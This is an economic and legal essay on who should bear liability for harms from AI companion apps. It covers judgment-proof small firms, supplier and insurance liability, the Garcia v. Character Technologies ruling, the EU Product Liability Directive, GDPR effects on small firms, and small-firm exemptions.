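The safeguards cost $100,000 and reduce the expected harm to society by $400,000, from $500,000 to $100,000. But the firm can lose only its $500,000 in assets, so its own expected loss falls by just $20,000, from $25,000 to $5,000, and it doesn't buy the safeguards. It would need $2.5 million in assets for the safeguards to save it as much as they cost.

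The result is slightly better under a negligence rule, which makes the firm pay only if it was careless. If a court would accept the safeguards as reasonable care, buying them removes the firm's liability and saves it $25,000. Shavell concludes that negligence rules generally make poor firms more careful. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, ranks the rules the other way when care costs money rather than effort. The disagreement doesn't matter for a firm with $500,000, because it buys no safeguards under either rule.

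Limited assets also encourage firms to enter a dangerous business. If the firm makes $50,000 a year before any accident, it has a reason to keep operating without safeguards, even though the app causes $500,000 of expected harm.

Real founders have other motives. Many would put up a crisis line because they don't want a user to die, and some would worry about their reputation. The model shows only that the threat of a lawsuit adds little to these motives when the firm is poor.

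### Making someone else pay

The obvious remedy is to add a defendant with more money. The table shows how much the same safeguards would save different payers.

| Who pays for the harm | Most they can lose | Expected saving from safeguards | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | $500,000 | $20,000 | No |
| The firm and an owner with $1 million | $1.5 million | $60,000 | No |
| The supplier, for a fifth of the harm | $2 million | $80,000 | No |
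| The supplier, for all that the firm can't pay | $9.5 million | $380,000 | Yes |
| An insurer, for everything | $10 million | $400,000 | Yes |

Shavell writes that extending liability to another party works to the degree that the party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. In version A, where the firm rents its model, the supplier could refuse to serve the firm until it bought the safeguards. Even then, the supplier's expected liability would be $95,000, more than the roughly $72,000 a year it made from the account in the earlier example. It would have to raise its price or close the account, even though the firm had done everything right. In version B, where the firm has downloaded an open model, the supplier can't inspect the firm or charge it more. It can only make its next model safer or stop releasing models.

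A supplier that pays for only a fifth of the harm wouldn't find the safeguards worth buying for its customer. Splitting liability fairly may therefore leave nobody with enough reason to prevent the harm.

Compulsory insurance works better in theory. If the insurer can see whether the firm has the safeguards, a fair premium is $500,000 without them and $100,000 with them. The firm therefore buys the safeguards, and pays $200,000 in all for them and the premium, about 14% of its annual revenue. It would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because 95% of the premium would cover harm that it could otherwise leave uncompensated.

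The scheme fails if the insurer can't see what the firm does. The premium then stays at $500,000, which is everything the firm owns, no matter how much it spends on safety. Even if the firm could pay, insurance might make it less careful, since it would no longer be risking its own assets. An insurer can test an age gate in five minutes by entering a false birth date, but it would find it much harder to track persona instructions that the firm rewrites every week.

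Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep out firms that should be allowed to operate. The problem is clearest with a minimum-asset rule. A law that let only companies with $10 million in assets sell companion apps would exclude every small firm, including one that had the safeguards and could easily pay for the $100,000 of expected harm that remained.

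Personal liability has a limited effect because most founders aren't rich. In the example, an owner with $1 million still gains too little from the safeguards to justify buying them. He may buy them anyway if he is afraid of losing his house. The averages in the table don't account for that fear. But he may also live abroad, put the house in his wife's name or not own one. Shavell mentions prison as a deterrent for people with little money, but notes that imprisonment is expensive for society.

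A rule that requires the safeguards doesn't depend on an accident happening first, but it still depends on enforcement. If the penalty for ignoring the rule took all of the firm's $500,000, complying would save the firm money only if it thought its chance of being caught was at least about one in six. The rule also wouldn't get any more money to the victims of accidents that still happen.

### Google as a component maker

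Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after becoming attached to chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company, its two founders and Google. A spokesman for Google said it hadn't created, designed or managed the app or any component of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. Her order, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), sets out two ways in which the maker of a component can be liable under Florida law:

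- the component was itself defective and caused the harm;
- the component's maker substantially participated in building it into the product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was invented and first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and technology to the app, and that the product couldn't have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The judge wrote that Character.AI's use of technology similar to what Google had made public wouldn't have been enough, but Garcia had alleged much closer involvement. In an earlier Florida case that the judge cited, a company that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn hadn't participated substantially enough.

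The judge also allowed a claim that Google aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it, so ignoring warning signs or selling a routine service isn't enough. Garcia pointed to internal Google reports on the dangers of LaMDA, the model she said Character.AI was built on. She also alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs.

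At that stage the judge had to assume that everything in the complaint was true. Google and Character.AI settled the case in January 2026, before anyone had proved that Google supplied a component. The terms aren't public.

The ruling is therefore only a modest warning to ordinary suppliers. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes the case's unusual history, in which Character.AI was developed in Google, spun out and then partly brought back. A supplier that rents a model to the ten-person firm on standard terms is far less involved. It could say it had no part in designing the girlfriend app and gave the firm the same service as everyone else. A victim might do better with the first kind of component claim, arguing that the model itself is defective because, say, it encourages self-harm late in long conversations. If other app makers had already reported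 the fault, the supplier would find it harder to deny knowing about it.

Another part of the ruling makes such claims harder. The judge treated Character.AI as a product only where the harm came from the app's design, not from ideas or expressions in it. Her examples of alleged design faults included the lack of age checks and of ways to report a problem, and the characters' human mannerisms. A model supplier may be responsible for some of the mannerisms, but it doesn't build the app's age checks.

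The founders' case shows why it is hard to reach an owner's money by suing his company. In Florida, a plaintiff must show that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that he used it fraudulently or improperly, and that this caused the injury. Owning all the shares isn't enough. The judge didn't decide whether Garcia could meet this test, but gave her time to gather evidence. A plaintiff can still sue a founder for his own acts, such as writing a persona that tells users to keep secrets from their parents.

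### The EU's new product-liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive spells out much of what American judges are working out case by case. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers software, whether it runs on the user's phone or a distant server. The maker of a defective product must pay for the resulting injury even if it wasn't careless. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely.

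Under the directive, a component can be intangible, so a language model built into an app could be one. If a defective model makes the app defective, the supplier and the app maker are both liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. This is the most valuable part of the directive for someone harmed by a firm that can't pay damages. But the supplier is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the app maker's instructions. If the ten-person firm instructed the model to make users feel guilty about leaving, the supplier would have a good defense.

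Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules don't define "substantial", a change qualifies if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. Fine-tuning a general model on romantic dialogue could meet that test if it made the model worse at handling talk of suicide. The ten-person firm is already liable for its app as a whole, so the main effect is that the model's supplier can blame the fine-tuning.

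The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into its product can be liable for the software's defects, but the original developer isn't. In version B, the ten-person firm might therefore be the only defendant. It is unclear whether a large company that gives away a model to promote its other services is acting outside a commercial activity.

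The directive also limits the kinds of harm it covers to death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. A man who talks to his AI companion all night and stops seeing his friends has no claim unless he develops a medical condition as a result. A leak of his chats doesn't by itself give him a claim either.

The directive also doesn't require anyone to carry insurance. It allows but does not require governments to set up funds to compensate people when the liable company is insolvent.

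### What the GDPR did to small firms

The best evidence on what digital rules cost small firms comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American firms, EU firms had 17.6% fewer deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. Some or all of this gap could reflect a rise in American investment rather than a fall in Europe, and 2018 was an exceptionally good year for American venture capital. The study also covers only the law's first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would act.

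*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, examines 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The researchers attributed the departure of about a third of the apps to the GDPR and found that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

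Many of the apps that left may have had hardly any users. The researchers reply that nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also loses some future hits. A more serious doubt is that Google was tightening its own rules and removing poor-quality apps in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the law caused.

The effect on competition seems to have been briefer. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small ones, and concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had disappeared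 overall by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted among advertising companies.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) found that companies exposed to the GDPR lost about 8% of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

Together these studies make it likely that the GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones, at least at first. The size of the lasting damage is much less certain. None of the four studies estimated the value of the privacy people gained.

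### Would fewer companion apps be a loss?

Companion laws cover far fewer businesses than the GDPR, so they can't do comparable damage to the whole economy, but they could be harder on the firms they do cover. A rough estimate prepared for California's attorney general in 2019 put the initial cost of complying with the state's general privacy law at $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That $50,000 is 3.5% of a year's revenue for the ten-person firm and more than 40 years' revenue for Noé Campo, who was earning about $100 a month from Seewa AI.

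If companion apps closed in response to rules at the same rate as apps in Google's store did, about 112 of the 337 that were earning money in mid-2025 would close. This might affect few paying customers, since a small minority of those apps took most of the revenue. But an app that earns little can have many users, as OpenCharacter did.

The estimate of lost consumer benefit is a poor fit for companion apps because it relies on use as a sign that people value an app. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, manipulative replies to users' goodbyes kept people chatting, but not because they enjoyed it, so losing those extra minutes would be little loss. Some students, however, credited Replika with stopping them from acting on suicidal thoughts, and a law that closed the app would take away something they valued highly.

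Where users go next also matters. General assistants did far better than companions in Brewster and colleagues' tests, so users who moved to the typical assistant would probably be safer in a crisis, though those who moved to an anonymous foreign website might not be.

In the worked example, running the app safely costs $200,000 a year: $100,000 for safeguards and $100,000 for the remaining harm. If the firm's profit and the enjoyment its users get beyond what they pay add up to less than that, society is better off without the app. The law succeeds when an app closes because it can't make money without children, or when a nudification site closes for any reason, but it does harm when a careful grief-support service closes because its owner can't work out whether the law applies to her.

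### Which kinds of relief would exempt the ten-person firm?

Legislators can ease the rules for small firms in several ways, some of which give much more relief than others. The firm in the table has ten staff, 10,000 subscribers and $1.44 million in revenue.

| Kind of relief | Example | Is the ten-person firm exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | Colorado's proposed $5 million | Yes, from everything |
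| Limit on staff and turnover | EU rule on protecting minors on online platforms | Yes |
| Number of users | EU duties for services with 45 million monthly users | Yes |
| Later audits | California's SB 1119 | Only from audits, until 2032 |
| Lighter record-keeping | GDPR relief for firms with under 250 staff | No, because it regularly handles sensitive data |
| Lower maximum fines | EU AI Act | No, but it risks less |
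| Duties set by type of use | California's and New York's companion laws | No |

A revenue exemption is simple, and Andreessen Horowitz is right that firms with more revenue can better afford lawyers. Revenue is also a very rough guide to whether a firm can pay the people it harms. Exempting the poorest firms therefore removes the rules from the firms that lawsuits deter least. If a ten-person firm has no legal duty to add safeguards, and too few assets at risk in a lawsuit to make them worthwhile, its only remaining reasons to add them are its conscience and its reputation.

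Lower fines have a similar drawback. The AI Act caps fines for banned practices, such as harmful manipulation, at the higher of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For small firms the cap is the lower of the two, which is about $101,000 for the firm in the worked example. If the same cap applied to missing safeguards, that firm would buy the safeguards only if it expected at least about a four-in-five chance of being caught without them.

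A threshold based on users would at least reflect the number of people at risk, and it would cover a free app with a million users that a revenue threshold would miss. But it would have to be very low to cover the ten-person firm, and even with a threshold of 20,000 users, 300 apps just below it could have almost six million users in total.

Duties that depend on the type of use don't have this gap. Under the GDPR's record-keeping rule, a bakery with ten staff often doesn't have to keep records of data it handles only occasionally, but a ten-person firm that stores sexual conversations does have to keep records. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the exemption's size limit to 750 staff while keeping the duty for high-risk uses of data, which would probably still include storing thousands of people's intimate chats.

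A duty based on use can cost Campo as much as it costs a company with a hundred times his revenue. This hardly matters for a duty like adding a message with a crisis number, which takes an afternoon, but an outside audit could cost more than a small app earns. Governments can also make a duty cheaper without waiving it, for example by publishing a standard crisis protocol that any firm may copy. SB 1119 already accepts age signals from phones and app stores, so a developer working alone doesn't have to build his own age check.
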